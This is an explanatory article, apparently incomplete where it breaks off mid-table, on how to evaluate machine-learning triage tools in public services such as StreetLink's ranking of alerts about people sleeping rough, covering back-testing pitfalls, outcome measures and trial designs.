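# Evaluating a machine-learning triage tool in a public outreach service

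## The outreach service, the ranking tool and what an evaluation must measure

Many public services, including child protection hotlines, mental health teams and street outreach services, receive more requests for help than their staff can follow up. Some of them use a machine-learning model as a ranking tool. The model learns from the records of past cases to score each new case, and staff deal with the highest-scored cases first. An evaluation should find out whether the tool changes what happens to people, including how many the service reaches, how soon, and who gains or loses under the new order. Accurate predictions are not enough to show this, because staff may ignore the scores, or follow them and save an hour without benefiting anyone.

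StreetLink is a service in England and Wales for people sleeping rough (in the open air, or in cars, stairwells and other places unfit to live in). It is a good example of the difficulties because the developers of its ranking tool published both the design and a plan for testing it.

### From alert to outcome

StreetLink began in England in 2012 and in Wales in 2016. Two charities, Homeless Link and St Mungo's, ran it with public money for most of its history. Anyone who sees a person sleeping rough can send an alert with the location and a description, and people sleeping rough can send one about themselves.

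*A recommendation and risk classification system for connecting rough sleepers* (Wilde, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the service handled alerts. Volunteers read most of them, checking that an outreach team could reach the location and did not already visit it as a known hotspot. They also looked for evidence that the person had bedded down there or was likely to, and for a description good enough to find them by. A simple rule flagged an alert as a possible duplicate if there had been another within 50 metres in the past week, and the volunteers then checked it. An alert that passed was sent as a referral to one of more than 300 local service providers, whose team went out to look for the person and reported back.

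The last two steps could take days and were not guaranteed. Outreach teams in London aimed to go out within one to three nights, according to StreetLink's presentation slides. Reports were due back within ten days, but *Evaluation of the StreetLink project* (Moisl, Albanese and colleagues, 2018), a study by the charity Crisis for Homeless Link, found that some local authorities did not answer StreetLink's requests for an update.

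Between 2012 and 2019, StreetLink received 281,000 alerts. Staff turned 170,000 of them into referrals, and teams found the person in 39,000 cases, or 14% of alerts and 23% of referrals.

One reason for the low figures is that alerts quickly go out of date. Wilde and colleagues estimate that much of the information is useful for about a day, because people sleeping rough move around and their circumstances change at short notice. Moisl and colleagues spoke to people who had referred themselves. One person in Kent waited a month for a team and kept moving because it wasn't safe to stay in one place. Another, in Brent, could not go for food or to a toilet without risking missing the team. The official *Rough sleeping snapshot in England* for autumn 2025 gives an idea of the turnover, reporting that 2.3 times as many people slept rough over the month of December 2025 as on a single night that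 month.

Waiting for review takes up part of that day. The queue is longest in bad weather, when delay is most dangerous, and a burst of publicity can also lengthen it. An official in Tower Hamlets, in east London, recalled that after one big promotion, a couple of days would pass before the outreach team received a referral, by which time the person might have gone. The order in which volunteers read alerts could plausibly affect how many people the teams find, so a ranking tool might help.

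### Two models and two uses

In 2019 a team from Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship programme hosted by the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Warwick, built two models with Homeless Link. The Positive Outcome Model predicts whether an outreach team will find the person within a week of a referral. It learned only from alerts that had become referrals, because nobody looked for the people reported in the others. The Referral Model predicts whether StreetLink's staff would turn an alert into a referral.

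Both are random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. Each forest has 10,000 trees, and each tree sorts alerts through a series of yes-or-no questions. The questions draw on 270 features of an alert, including the weather, the number of recent alerts and finds nearby, and the number of words in the description.

The second model, which predicts what staff already do, was built for comparison with the first. Where the first model gives an alert a high score and the second gives it a low one, StreetLink may be passing over somebody whom a team could find. Wilde and colleagues placed roughly 20% of alerts from February 2019 in this group, and alerts about women were more common in it than elsewhere. They connect this with the tendency of women sleeping rough to hide for safety. The result is worth following up, but the evidence is weak so far. Some of these alerts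 were duplicates, for which a second visit would find nobody new, and the high scores for the rest are extrapolated from alerts that staff referred.

The developers proposed two uses for the Positive Outcome Model. StreetLink could send alerts above some score to the local team without volunteer review. All other alerts would stay in the review queue, with the highest-scored at the front.

Reordering the queue and referring alerts automatically are different interventions. Reordering changes when a volunteer reads an alert but need not change the decision, although alerts moved to the back will wait longer. Automatic referral removes the human check, so it can change which alerts become referrals, and it also frees volunteers for the harder cases. If StreetLink had introduced both at once and the number of people found had risen, nobody would have known which of the two to keep.

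### The planned evaluation and what became of it

The developers knew that testing the model on old records was only a first step. Its found rate on past data was at least 15% better than StreetLink's own, which they took as grounds for a trial. They planned "a series of randomized control trials and observational studies" lasting a year or more. One line of testing would directly measure whether the outcome rate, here the share of cases in which a team finds the person, changes when the tool influences which alerts become referrals. The other would measure whether the tool shortens decision time, meaning the time from an alert's arrival to the staff decision on it, and whether teams then find more people because the referrals are fresher.

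No result from any of these studies appears to be public. It is also unclear whether the tool ever ranked a live alert. Wilde and colleagues described deployment as "already underway", but an article on the news site Sifted that quotes one of the developers described the model as "yet to be implemented".

The service then changed hands. On 17 May 2023 the government signed a contract for a new digital platform with Home Connections, a social enterprise that makes housing software, according to the award notice on Find Tender, *Provision of a Public-Focused Digital Service*. The old app stopped working on 29 September and the new platform opened the next day. Unboxed, the company that did the user research and design, describes better prompts for the public, less paperwork for outreach staff and a study of how St Mungo's triages alerts, but does not mention a machine-learning ranking. Anyone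 who took up the plan today would have a different alert form and would probably need to train the model again.

The plan is still a sensible one to think through, and doing so takes a few ideas from the statistics of cause and effect.

### What it means for the tool to have an effect

Suppose an alert reports a man in a shop doorway. With the tool, a volunteer would read the alert on Tuesday afternoon and the team would find him that night. Without it, the volunteer would read the alert on Wednesday, after he had moved on. Statisticians call these the two potential outcomes of the case. Y(1) is the outcome with the tool and Y(0) is the outcome without it, and each equals 1 if the team finds him and 0 if it does not. The effect of the tool on this alert is Y(1) − Y(0) = 1 − 0 = 1.

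Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same alert, because it goes through StreetLink only once, with the tool or without it. An evaluation can hope to estimate the average effect over many alerts, which is the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). To estimate the second average, it needs a control group of cases, people, teams or areas that the service handles without the tool during the same period. If a lottery decides which of these get the tool, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, and the difference in their average outcomes estimates the effect.

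Without a lottery, the groups may differ in some other way that also affects the outcome, which is called confounding. Suppose StreetLink had given the tool to London and used the rest of England as the control group. In the figures Moisl and colleagues collected, 52% of London referrals ended with the person not found, against 36% for England as a whole. Because of that existing gap, a tool with no effect would have looked harmful, and one that helped might have too.

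The same evaluation had no control group at all, and Moisl and colleagues concluded that they could not answer one of its questions, whether StreetLink gets people off the streets faster. StreetLink's records did not include the date a person moved into accommodation. The London records available to them covered only people with a StreetLink referral, so there was nobody to compare them with. Even the complete records would not have been enough, since outreach teams meet many of the same people on their ordinary rounds. Moisl and colleagues did note that 200 to 250 London referrals a quarter ended in accommodation, and that this figure could support a case for StreetLink if one assumes that these people would otherwise have had no such help. That assumption is a guess about Y(0), which a control group is meant to estimate.

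Volunteers might not use the tool even when a lottery assigns it to their shift. Suppose the lottery divides a year's shifts into two groups, and each group receives 10,000 alerts (the numbers are invented). On the shifts assigned the tool, volunteers open the ranked list for 6,000 alerts. For the other 4,000, which come in on the busiest shifts, they use the old queue.

| Group | Alerts | People found | Share of alerts |
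|---|---|---|---|
| Tool shifts, ranked list used | 6,000 | 1,320 | 22% |
| Tool shifts, ranked list not used | 4,000 | 480 | 12% |
| All tool shifts | 10,000 | 1,800 | 18% |
| Control shifts | 10,000 | 1,600 | 16% |

The safe comparison is between 18% and 16%, the rates for the two groups as the lottery assigned them, whether or not staff used the tool or reached the person. The difference, called the intention-to-treat effect, is two percentage points, or 200 more people found. Comparing 22% with 16% would give a gain of six points, but that comparison is confounded by the volunteers' own choices, because the 22% comes from quieter shifts, on which teams would have found more people anyway.

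The figure estimates what happens when a manager gives the tool to the service's current staff. It is less informative about what the tool could do if everybody used it. An evaluation should therefore also record how often staff used the tool. Otherwise, if a good tool has a small effect because staff rarely used it, readers may conclude that the tool is bad.

### From a score to a lasting benefit

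The tool can help someone only if its score changes a decision, either about which alert a volunteer reads next or about whether an alert becomes a referral. The decision must then come early enough to make a difference. Teams look for people at night, so a referral that arrives at noon instead of three in the afternoon may gain nothing, while one that arrives at six in the evening instead of the next morning may let a team start looking a night earlier.

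The local team must also have the capacity to act. An outreach worker in Tower Hamlets told Moisl and colleagues that the team had 24 hours to look for each person referred and, on average, failed to find 65% of them. Automatic referral could save StreetLink's volunteers less time than it added to that team's work. Once a team finds someone, it must have something to offer that the person wants.

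The tool's effect shrinks at each step from faster decisions to housing. Suppose that out of 10,000 alerts the tool brings forward 3,000 by enough to matter, and that among these the share of people found rises from 20% to 26%. Suppose too, optimistically, that nobody else has to wait longer as a result. Outreach teams would then find 180 more people. If a quarter of them go on to housing, that is 45 more people housed per 10,000 alerts, a gain of less than half a percentage point. An evaluation that measures only housing could easily miss this gain, while one that measures only decision time would show a large improvement but not whether it helped anyone. There is a good case for measuring every step, if only because the measurements could help show where things went wrong if the final result is disappointing.

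### The choice of denominator

A ranking tool can change the denominator of an outcome rate as well as the numerator. In a hypothetical month with 1,500 alerts, staff using the old system make 1,000 referrals and the teams find 260 people. With the tool, staff refer only the 500 highest-scoring alerts and the teams find 200.

| | Old system | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,500 | 1,500 |
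| Referrals | 1,000 | 500 |
| People found | 260 | 200 |
| Found, as a share of referrals | 26% | 40% |
| Found, as a share of alerts | 17% | 13% |

The share of referrals that succeed has gone from 26% to 40%, and 60 fewer people have had help.

That result is not necessarily bad. If the 200 are among the original 260, the 500 referrals that staff no longer make would have found 60 people, a rate of 12%. If the teams use the time saved to find more than 60 people in some other way, the service does better overall, but the evaluation has to count those people to show it. StreetLink's staff seem to prefer making the extra referrals. In the notes to their public code, the Alan Turing Institute's *Improving Systems for Connecting Rough Sleepers to Services Through Prioritisation of Alerts*, the developers explain that StreetLink may refer an alert even when the information is imperfect, because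 it would rather send a team to find nobody than miss someone who is there. By that standard, the old system in the example was working well, since it found 60 more people.

The remedy is to use a denominator that the tool cannot alter. The number of alerts received is usually suitable, as is a period of time, such as in people found per week. The number of referrals is unsuitable because the tool influences which alerts become referrals.

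Several alerts may concern the same person. A Homeless Link representative gave Moisl and colleagues the example of 100 reports in half an hour from outside the same tube station. This can make Unboxed's figures misleading. On the old app, 21% of alerts led to a person being found. Since the relaunch, the service has received more than 100,000 alerts and connected 16,000 individuals with support, a ratio of about 16%. These percentages can't show which platform works better, because the first counts alerts that led to a find and the second counts individuals who reached support services.

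An evaluation also needs a rule for missing reports. Local services never reported back on 13% of referrals in England, but only 2% in London. If the evaluation counts missing reports as "not found", a tool that steers referrals towards areas with higher response rates could appear to find more people even if it doesn't.

### Found and housed

In the Positive Outcome Model, success means that a team found the person within a week. This is a reasonable outcome to predict because it is known quickly and StreetLink already records it, but it falls some way short of the service's purpose.

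Of 86,608 referral outcomes in England that Moisl and colleagues tabulated, 4,367 (5%) ended in accommodation. In another 7% the person was engaging with services, and in 2% the team found someone who did not want to engage. More recent London figures cover everyone whom outreach teams recorded on the streets, whether or not they had been referred. Homeless Link's *Fall in rough sleeping in London as local action drives positive change* (2026) reports that there were 12,938 such people in the year to March 2026, of whom 4,893 (38%) moved into accommodation with the help of outreach teams and other services. The 5% is a share of referrals and the 38% a share of people, but in both datasets most cases did not end in accommodation.

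Official announcements can blur the distinction. *Thousands sleeping rough offered a route off the streets* (2026), a press release from the housing ministry (MHCLG), counts more than 3,000 people who received an offer, which is an earlier step than a move. The Mayor of London's *Mayor calls for life-saving Streetlink app to be reinstated* (2023) reports later outcomes. It credits StreetLink alerts with helping nearly 2,000 people into emergency accommodation or an assessment hub in a year, and says 85% of them left rough sleeping "as a result", a causal claim made without a control group.

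The choice between "found" and "housed" as the outcome can also affect who is ranked first. In England, 47% of the referrals people made for themselves through StreetLink ended in "not found", against 33% of those made by someone else. Yet 10% of self-referrals ended in accommodation, against 4% of the others. A model that learns to predict who will be found could well move self-referrals down the queue, even though they more often end in accommodation. An evaluation that counted only how many people were found would record this as an improvement.

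Housing is still an awkward main outcome for a trial because it is rare, can take months, and depends on the supply of beds, which a ranking tool cannot influence. The likely compromise is to judge the tool mainly on the number of people found per alert received, and to follow those people long enough to learn how many were housed and whether they stayed housed. That requires someone to start recording each person's move-in date before the trial begins.

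## What tests on past data can show before a trial

Before trying a ranking tool on live cases, developers can test it on old ones. They train the model on some of the records, use it to rank other past cases, and count how many of the highest-ranked ended in success. Such a test costs little and can expose a useless model within days. It is much less useful for showing that a model would do better than the staff, for reasons that StreetLink's figures illustrate.

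### Training on the past, testing on the next month

At StreetLink, training the model on a random four-fifths of the alerts and testing it on the rest would probably overstate its performance. The public often sends several alerts about the same person, so the model could be trained on one of them, along with the result of the team's visit, and tested on another.

Wilde and colleagues used forward-chaining validation, training on earlier months and testing on the next one. StreetLink had changed the way it collected data in December 2017, so they started with that month. The first model trained on December's data and ranked the alerts of January 2018. The second trained on December and January and ranked February's alerts, and so on up to February 2019. The published results are averages over these test months.

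Splitting the records by month can still let later information into the training data. A team might report on 4 February about an alert from 30 January. If the training data included that report, a model dated 31 January would be using information nobody had at the time. The developers therefore accepted only outcomes that arrived within a week, and left a week-long gap between the training and test periods. They left another week after the test period so that its last alerts had time to get a result. Local teams had ten days to report, so the one-week limit probably excluded some slower reports.

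Information from the future can also get into a test through the model's features, a problem called data leakage. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in a model built to predict which tenants facing eviction would become homeless. One strong predictor was whether a tenant's age had been recorded or estimated. The source database updated ages in existing records, so if a tenant gave their age when using a service after the prediction date, it appeared in the old record. A recorded age was therefore partly a sign that the tenant had later used social services. Splitting the data by date would not have caught this, because the old record had changed.

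### Precision, found rate and recall

StreetLink's developers scored each month's ranking by looking at the top k alerts, for various values of k. Let F be the number of these in which a team found the person, N the number in which a team looked and did not, and U the number with an unknown outcome, so that k = F + N + U. Let T be the number of people found from all the month's alerts. Then

- precision at k = F / (F + N)
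- found rate at k = F / k
- recall at k = F / T

The table gives some of the results for the Positive Outcome Model. The second column comes from multiplying k by the found rate.

| k | People found | Outcome unknown | Precision | Found rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 207 | 189 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 361 | 419 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
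| 3,000 | 909 | 1,309 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 7,000 | 1,930 | 3,531 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

Of the 50 highest-scored alerts in an average month, teams found the person in a little over 29 cases, and the outcome of another 13 is unknown. Precision is the share found among the 37 alerts with known outcomes, which is roughly 0.80. The found rate is the share found among all 50, with unknown outcomes counted as failures, which is 0.59. If teams could have found all 13, the true figure would be about 0.85.

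Comparing the precision of 0.80 with StreetLink's own rate of about 0.26 would be misleading, because StreetLink's rate is the number of people found divided by all referrals, including those with no clear result. The found rate is a closer match. Even the model's top 7,000 alerts, which would cover most of a typical month, have a precision of 0.57.

Recall at k = 3,000 is 0.68, meaning that 68% of the people whom teams found were in the model's top 3,000. The denominator excludes people whom StreetLink missed, so a model could have perfect recall and still miss all of them.

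### The claim of "at least 15%"

From January 2018 to February 2019, StreetLink's found rate averaged 0.2645. The model's found rate was 0.303 at k = 3,000 and almost the same at k = 4,000, which is close to the average number of referrals a month. The developers' figure of at least 15% appears to be the relative gain between these rates (0.303 ÷ 0.2645 ≈ 1.15). The absolute difference is just under four percentage points.

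Wilde and colleagues add that the gain would mean connecting with "over 350 more" people a month in the busiest part of winter. Teams found 2,323 people in the busiest month, January 2019, and 15% of that is 348. But StreetLink made 8,867 referrals that month, and the published results stop at k = 7,000, where the found rate has fallen to 0.276 and the relative gain to about 4%. A 4% gain on 2,323 is about 90 people.

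In fact the old records could not have shown any extra people that January. Suppose the model had chosen its own 8,867 alerts from the month. The records contain 2,323 finds, all of them from alerts that staff referred. A perfect model would put all 2,323 on its list and have a found rate of 2,323 ÷ 8,867, or 26.2%, exactly the same as StreetLink's. Comparing the two at the same number of referrals, as the developers proposed, sounds fair, but the best the model can do is draw. (The published tables don't match exactly. At k = 7,000, the found rate and recall imply about 2,600 finds a month, more than StreetLink's own figures show for any month.)

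A gain can appear only where the model's list is shorter than the staff's, which seems to be the case at k = 3,000. Recall falls from 0.683 at k = 3,000 to 0.662 at k = 5,000. It could not fall if both averages covered the same months, because the longer list includes everyone on the shorter one. Presumably months with too few alerts drop out as k rises, leaving the busy months, when staff made many more than 3,000 referrals. Staff could also have raised their found rate by sending only the 3,000 referrals they felt surest of. The model should be compared with that shorter staff list, but StreetLink does not rank its referrals, and the developers acknowledge that this makes a rigorous comparison at lower k difficult.

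They also argue that the real gain is probably larger than 15%, because the found rate counts every unknown outcome as a failure. At k = 3,000 there are 909 finds and 1,309 unknown outcomes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 74%. The argument may be right, but it depends entirely on the alerts whose outcomes are unknown.

The model's scores help separate easier cases from harder ones. Teams found the person in 59% of its top 50 alerts and 30% of its top 3,000. This gives some support for automatically referring the very highest-scored alerts. However, staff had already referred at least 37 of the top 50, since those have a known outcome. Automatic referral would save volunteers' time and might get teams there sooner, but it would add few people StreetLink was not already looking for.

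### Alerts that nobody followed up

Outcomes are known only for the cases on which staff chose to act, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. It affects training as well as testing, because the Positive Outcome Model was trained only on referrals.

A model trained only on alerts that volunteers referred can overestimate the chance of success for the alerts they turned down. Suppose 1,000 alerts have very short descriptions. In 200 of them, the description still makes the location clear, so volunteers refer these alerts and teams find 80 people (40%). The other 800 are too vague, so volunteers turn them down, and teams would have found only 40 people (5%) had they looked. If the model's features capture the length of a description but not whether it is useful, the model will learn from the 200 that short alerts have a 40% chance of success. It will then give all 1,000 a high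 score, although the true rate is 120 in 1,000, or 12%.

Wilde and colleagues point out that StreetLink may not refer some good alerts in peak season because there are too many alerts to deal with. If the model picks out such an alert, it could be right, and StreetLink could be missing people whom teams would find.

The problem is worst for the roughly one-fifth of alerts that the outcome model scored high and the Referral Model scored low. The 2020 version of the developers' paper reports that staff had not referred most of these alerts. Yet many of the people the old system misses would have to come from this group. More old records of the same kind would not help. StreetLink would have to send teams out on some of these alerts, preferably a random sample, and see who they found.

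### A month's ranking and a day's queue

In the test, the model also ranks all of a month's alerts together, so an alert from 28 January can push one from 3 January off the list. Staff can never do this, because a volunteer on 3 January can choose only among the alerts waiting that day.

The developers found that weather was the most important characteristic for predicting the outcome of an alert. They took their weather data from a single point in London and summarised it by day. If they applied it as described, every alert from the same day had the same temperature, wind and chance of rain, wherever in the country it came from.

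Suppose 100 alerts arrive on a cold day and 100 on a mild day, and teams would find the person in 40% of the first group and 20% of the second (these numbers are also invented). A model that used only the weather would rank all the cold-day alerts above the mild-day ones. Its found rate at k = 100 would be 40%, against 30% for a random choice, which looks like a gain of a third. Now suppose staff can handle 50 alerts a day. The model gives every alert in a day's queue the same score, so staff are in effect choosing at random. They would find 20 people on the cold day and 10 on the mild one, or 30% of the alerts they handle, which is no better than a random choice.

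StreetLink's model had many other features, and some, such as the number of words in the description, vary between alerts on the same day. Weather may also help a little in combination with them, for example if a detailed description matters more in the rain. That the model would do worse on a daily queue than on a monthly list is therefore an inference, which the developers did not measure. Someone with the records could easily check it by ranking each day's alerts separately, taking as many from the top as staff handled that day, and adding up the results.

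A test on past data may also underrate the tool, because the recorded outcomes reflect the old delays. An alert that waited two days for a volunteer and ended in "not found" might have ended differently if the tool had put it first, but it would still count as a failure in the test. The test therefore cannot measure the benefit of a faster referral, which is the main reason for reordering the queue.

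### Shadow runs

A shadow run comes closer to real use. The model scores live cases as they come in, but staff do not see the scores and work as usual. The developers later compare the scores with the outcomes. Data from the future cannot leak into the scores, because they do not exist when the model scores a case. The run also shows whether the data arrive in time and in the form the model needs.

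Allegheny County's rental-assistance model went through both kinds of test. The county can pay overdue rent for some tenants facing eviction, but it has a waiting list and handles applications in the order they arrive. Vajiac and colleagues wanted to help the county approach people at high risk before they applied. Each month their model covers everyone who has had an active eviction case in the past four months and isn't currently homeless. It picks the 100 tenants most likely to use homelessness services in the next year, because the county can help 100 tenants a month.

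On past data, about 20 of the 100 tenants the model picked went on to use homelessness services, a precision of 0.20. Picking tenants at random would have given 0.02, and picking those who had waited longest since a court allowed their eviction, a rough stand-in for the county's own process, gave 0.03. Ranking people by how recently they had used homelessness services gave 0.15, so this simple rule would have achieved most of the improvement over the current process without machine learning. StreetLink's developers compared their model with the manual process and with a classifier that guessed at random. Comparing it with a simple rule, such as reading the alerts with the longest descriptions first, would have been a more demanding test.

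The old records also showed who might lose assistance if the model replaced the existing process. About half of the tenants who became homeless had never been homeless before, and the model identified only 4% of them, compared with 55% of those with a history of homelessness. In one group of tenants from September 2021, over 80% of those who received assistance under the existing process had no such history. Using the model instead would have moved money from these tenants to those who had been homeless before.

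For the shadow run, the developers drew up a list of 100 people as of 1 September 2022 and followed them until August 2023. Of these, 22 used homelessness services, close to the 20 that past data had suggested. With only 100 people, the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval about 15% to 31%). The result eases concern about leakage, but it could not show that the model beats the simple rule.

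The county's usual process gave rental assistance to 12 of the 100. Four of these used homelessness services anyway. Some of the other eight might have done so without the money, so the number who would have become homeless with no help could be from 22 to 30, assuming that the money never made things worse.

Vajiac and colleagues describe another 17 people on the list, who did not ask for help, received none and became homeless within the year. They write that the model would have led to assistance for these people. It would have given the county their names, but the county would still have had to reach them, and they would have had to accept help and meet the eligibility rules, which the model does not take into account. It is also unclear whether paying their rent would have kept them housed. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*, Erin Dalton, the director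 of the county's human services department, says that people at very high risk probably need more than money. A shadow run measures only the risk of becoming homeless, and the people at highest risk may not be the ones whom rent money helps most.

Staff never see the scores in a shadow run, so it cannot show whether they would act on them or whether anyone would be better off as a result. StreetLink would also still not learn what happened to the alerts it didn't refer, whereas Allegheny County records the use of homelessness services whether or not a person received rent money. But a shadow run would give StreetLink a ranking of each day's real queue, and it would not have to wait a year for the results because outcomes are due in a week or so.

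### Allegheny's trial

The developers planned to follow the shadow run with a randomised trial. In its simplest form, the county would draw up one list of people by its current process and another with the model, then choose at random who on each list received assistance. Comparing the people without assistance on the two lists would show which method picked out those at greater risk. Comparing people with and without assistance on the same list would show whether assistance prevented homelessness, and for whom. But the county would have to refuse eligible applicants it would normally have helped. As an alternative, the developers considered comparing people who happened to call when funds were available with people who happened to call when they were not.

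The county eventually chose a different arrangement. According to Baumann (2025), *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis by one of the developers, the model now produces a weekly list of about 30 people for the county and its partners to contact. If a family already has a child welfare caseworker, the caseworker makes the offer. A randomised trial of this outreach began in early 2025. The outreach adds to the old process, and the county still intends to serve everyone who applies, which avoids the worst of the ethical problem. No results appear to be public yet.

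County officials have described the early pilot as a success. According to a Harvard Kennedy School article, chief analytics officer Katy Collins said that many of the people who received assistance were still in stable housing. The article gives no figures and no control group, and the shadow run suggests that her statement is weak evidence of success. Of the 88 people on the shadow run's list who received no rental assistance, 70 did not use homelessness services during the year.

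A trial can also provide some of the same evidence as a shadow run, since its control group shows what happens to people with high scores who don't get the extra help. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in Johnson County, Kansas, that tested the accuracy of a model on new data and the value of outreach at the same time.

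## What to randomise and what the control group receives

A trial like the one in Johnson County, which offers outreach to some people with high risk scores and not to others, measures how outreach affects people at high risk. It does not show whether choosing people by score works better than the county's old method, or whether staff who see a score act on it. A trial designed to answer one of these three questions may not help answer the other two.

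### Three questions and three comparisons

At StreetLink, the questions would lead to the following comparisons.

| Question | One group | The other group | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does showing the score change decisions? | Volunteers see the score | The model computes the score, but volunteers do not see it | Share of alerts that volunteers refer, at each level of score |
| Does ordering alerts by score beat the present order? | A whole queue in order of score | A whole queue in the present order, with the same staff | People found per alert received |
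| Does a referral help people at a given score? | Alerts with that score that StreetLink refers | Alerts with the same score that it does not refer | Whether outreach teams reach the person anyway |

Ordering referrals by score can raise the found rate but reduce the number of extra people reached. In an invented example, outreach teams reach 40 of every 100 people with high scores if StreetLink refers them, and 25 if it does not, because the teams meet some of them on their ordinary rounds. Among people with lower scores, the teams reach 25 in 100 with a referral and 5 without. Referral helps both groups, but if there is room for only 100 referrals, referring people with high scores reaches 15 extra people, and referring people with lower scores reaches 20. Ordering by score would be a mistake here, even though it would raise the found rate from 25% to 40%.

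StreetLink's developers mostly wanted an answer to the second question, though the first is worth answering along the way.

### Randomising single alerts

The smallest unit StreetLink could randomise is a single alert. As each alert arrives, a computer could decide at random, with a 50% chance either way, whether to show the volunteer a score. That would give StreetLink thousands of units a month. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithms that advise people and found that 19% randomised single decisions, 69% randomised decision-makers and 4% randomised groups of decision-makers.

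If a coin flip decides which alerts show a score, volunteers may apply what they learn from those alerts to the rest. A volunteer who notices that alerts mentioning a tent tend to score highly may start to favour unscored alerts that mention one. The control group then gets some of the benefit of the tool, and the trial underestimates its effect. Volunteers might also spend longer on alerts with a score and hurry through the others, which would make the tool look better than it is. Researchers running a trial of a risk score in child protection planned a check for this in their entry in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry. They would count the characters that staff typed about each case, to see whether the tool changed the effort that went into control cases.

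Staff may also treat a score differently if they see it only some of the time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore the scores.

Their model is simple enough to apply to StreetLink. Let ρ be the change in the referral rate if volunteers always followed the score, and let s be the share of alerts that come with a score. Suppose volunteers follow a score with probability b + as, so they rely on scores more when they see them more often. The effect on the referral rate is ρ(b + as). With ρ = 20 percentage points, b = 0.3 and a = 0.4, a trial that shows scores for half the alerts would measure an effect of 20 × 0.5 = 10 points. If StreetLink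 then showed a score for every alert, the effect would be 20 × 0.7 = 14 points.

The trial can also overestimate the effect of full use. Suppose volunteers tire of high scores, so that the probability of following one is 0.55 minus 0.4 times the share of alerts on which they see a high score. If half of all alerts score highly, the trial would measure 20 × 0.45 = 9 points, but full use would give only 20 × 0.35 = 7 points.

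In simulations with the Dane County records, Raji and Liu found that changing how often each judge saw a score could alter the estimated effect tenfold for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. They had to assume how the judges would react, so the simulations show only that the error could be large. The researchers who ran the original trial tested for influence between cases and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the researchers tested only whether the order of the cases mattered. The share of cases with a score stayed at about half throughout, so the test could not detect an effect of changing that share.

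The tool can also affect control alerts through repeat reports. Suppose two passers-by report the same man, and one alert is randomised to each group. If the tool moves the alert in the tool group up the queue and a team finds him that night, the control alert may be recorded as a duplicate or as another success.

### Randomising people, workers, shifts or areas

Randomising people instead of alerts deals with the repeat reports. *Better Together* (2025) describes a child protection trial that randomised households, and children who were reported again stayed in their original group. The researchers assigned mothers to groups so that they could keep track of families that split up or moved in with others. However, the same workers dealt with both groups, so they could apply what they had learned from the scores in one group to the other.

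StreetLink would struggle to copy this, because a passer-by seldom knows the name of the person they report. It could use the location instead. According to Wilde and colleagues, StreetLink's duplicate check has a range of 500 metres and one week. In a city centre, that area could contain many people sleeping rough, and someone who moves a few streets every night would soon leave it.

A trial could instead give the tool to some volunteers and not to others, so that nobody has to switch between two ways of working. This is often the best choice where each worker has a separate caseload, but StreetLink's volunteers share a queue. Those with the tool would take the most promising alerts, and their colleagues would then find fewer people than they would have without the trial. Volunteers also talk to each other about which kinds of alert seem to score highly. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising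 whole sites or groups when staff influence each other or compete for the same resources.

Randomising shifts or days puts everybody on duty in the same group. The UK government's Evaluation Task Force gives a made-up example in its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (last updated in July 2025). Twelve officers check grant applications for 20 working days, and each day a random half of them use an AI system that flags possible fraud. This gives 120 officer-days with the system and 120 without, although the guidance lists 60 of each, apparently by mistake. The Task Force warns that switching back and forth may confuse the officers and produce different results from steady use. At StreetLink, a whole shift would have to use the same queue, and an alert that arrived during a control shift might still be waiting when a tool shift began.

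Areas are the largest practical unit to randomise. A trial of street outreach in England shows that local authorities will accept random assignment. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Test & Learn* (2024), researchers at Cardiff University randomly assigned eight local authority areas to have nurses working with their outreach teams and eight to carry on as usual. They first grouped the areas by government funding per person sleeping rough, so that neither arm would get most of the better-funded areas.

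The tool can affect control areas if people sleeping rough cross a boundary or neighbouring teams share members. A bigger obstacle at StreetLink is that central volunteers read alerts from the whole country. They would have to use a ranked queue for some areas and an ordinary one for others, and could apply what they learn from the rankings to the control areas, just as they could if single alerts were randomised. The number of alerts also varies greatly between areas, with London accounting for about 60% of them between 2012 and 2019.

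### Stepped-wedge and switchback trials

In a stepped-wedge trial, every area eventually gets the tool, and a lottery decides the order. With three groups of areas, the schedule might look like this.

| Group | October | November | December | January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old system | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| B | Old system | Old system | Tool | Tool |
| C | Old system | Old system | Old system | Tool |

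The most reliable comparisons are between areas in the same month. In November, group A has the tool and groups B and C are the controls. In December only group C is a control, and in January no controls remain. Comparing all the months with the tool to all the months without it would be a mistake, because most of the months with the tool come later in the winter. StreetLink's found rate rose from 26% in November 2018 to 31% in December and fell back to 26% in January, without any tool. If the service had introduced a tool everywhere on 1 December, it would have seen that five-point rise even if the tool had no effect, and the rise is slightly larger than the gain the developers hoped for.

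Managers often like this design because no area permanently goes without the tool. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's manual on evaluation, suggests it where evaluators can assign groups at random and in sequence. The design's drawback is that the service must promise the tool to every area before anyone knows whether it works.

A stepped wedge would suit automatic referral at StreetLink better than it would suit a reordered queue. Automatic referrals skip the volunteers, so the service could switch them on in one area after another without asking anyone to work in two ways. Some benefit would still reach the control areas, because the volunteers would have more time for alerts from those areas, so the trial would underestimate the total gain.

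Wang and Baiocchi propose an extended version for individual workers, in which some start using the tool at random times, some stop at random times, some have it throughout and some never do. Suppose the share of correct decisions in the tenth week is as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Worker's history with the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
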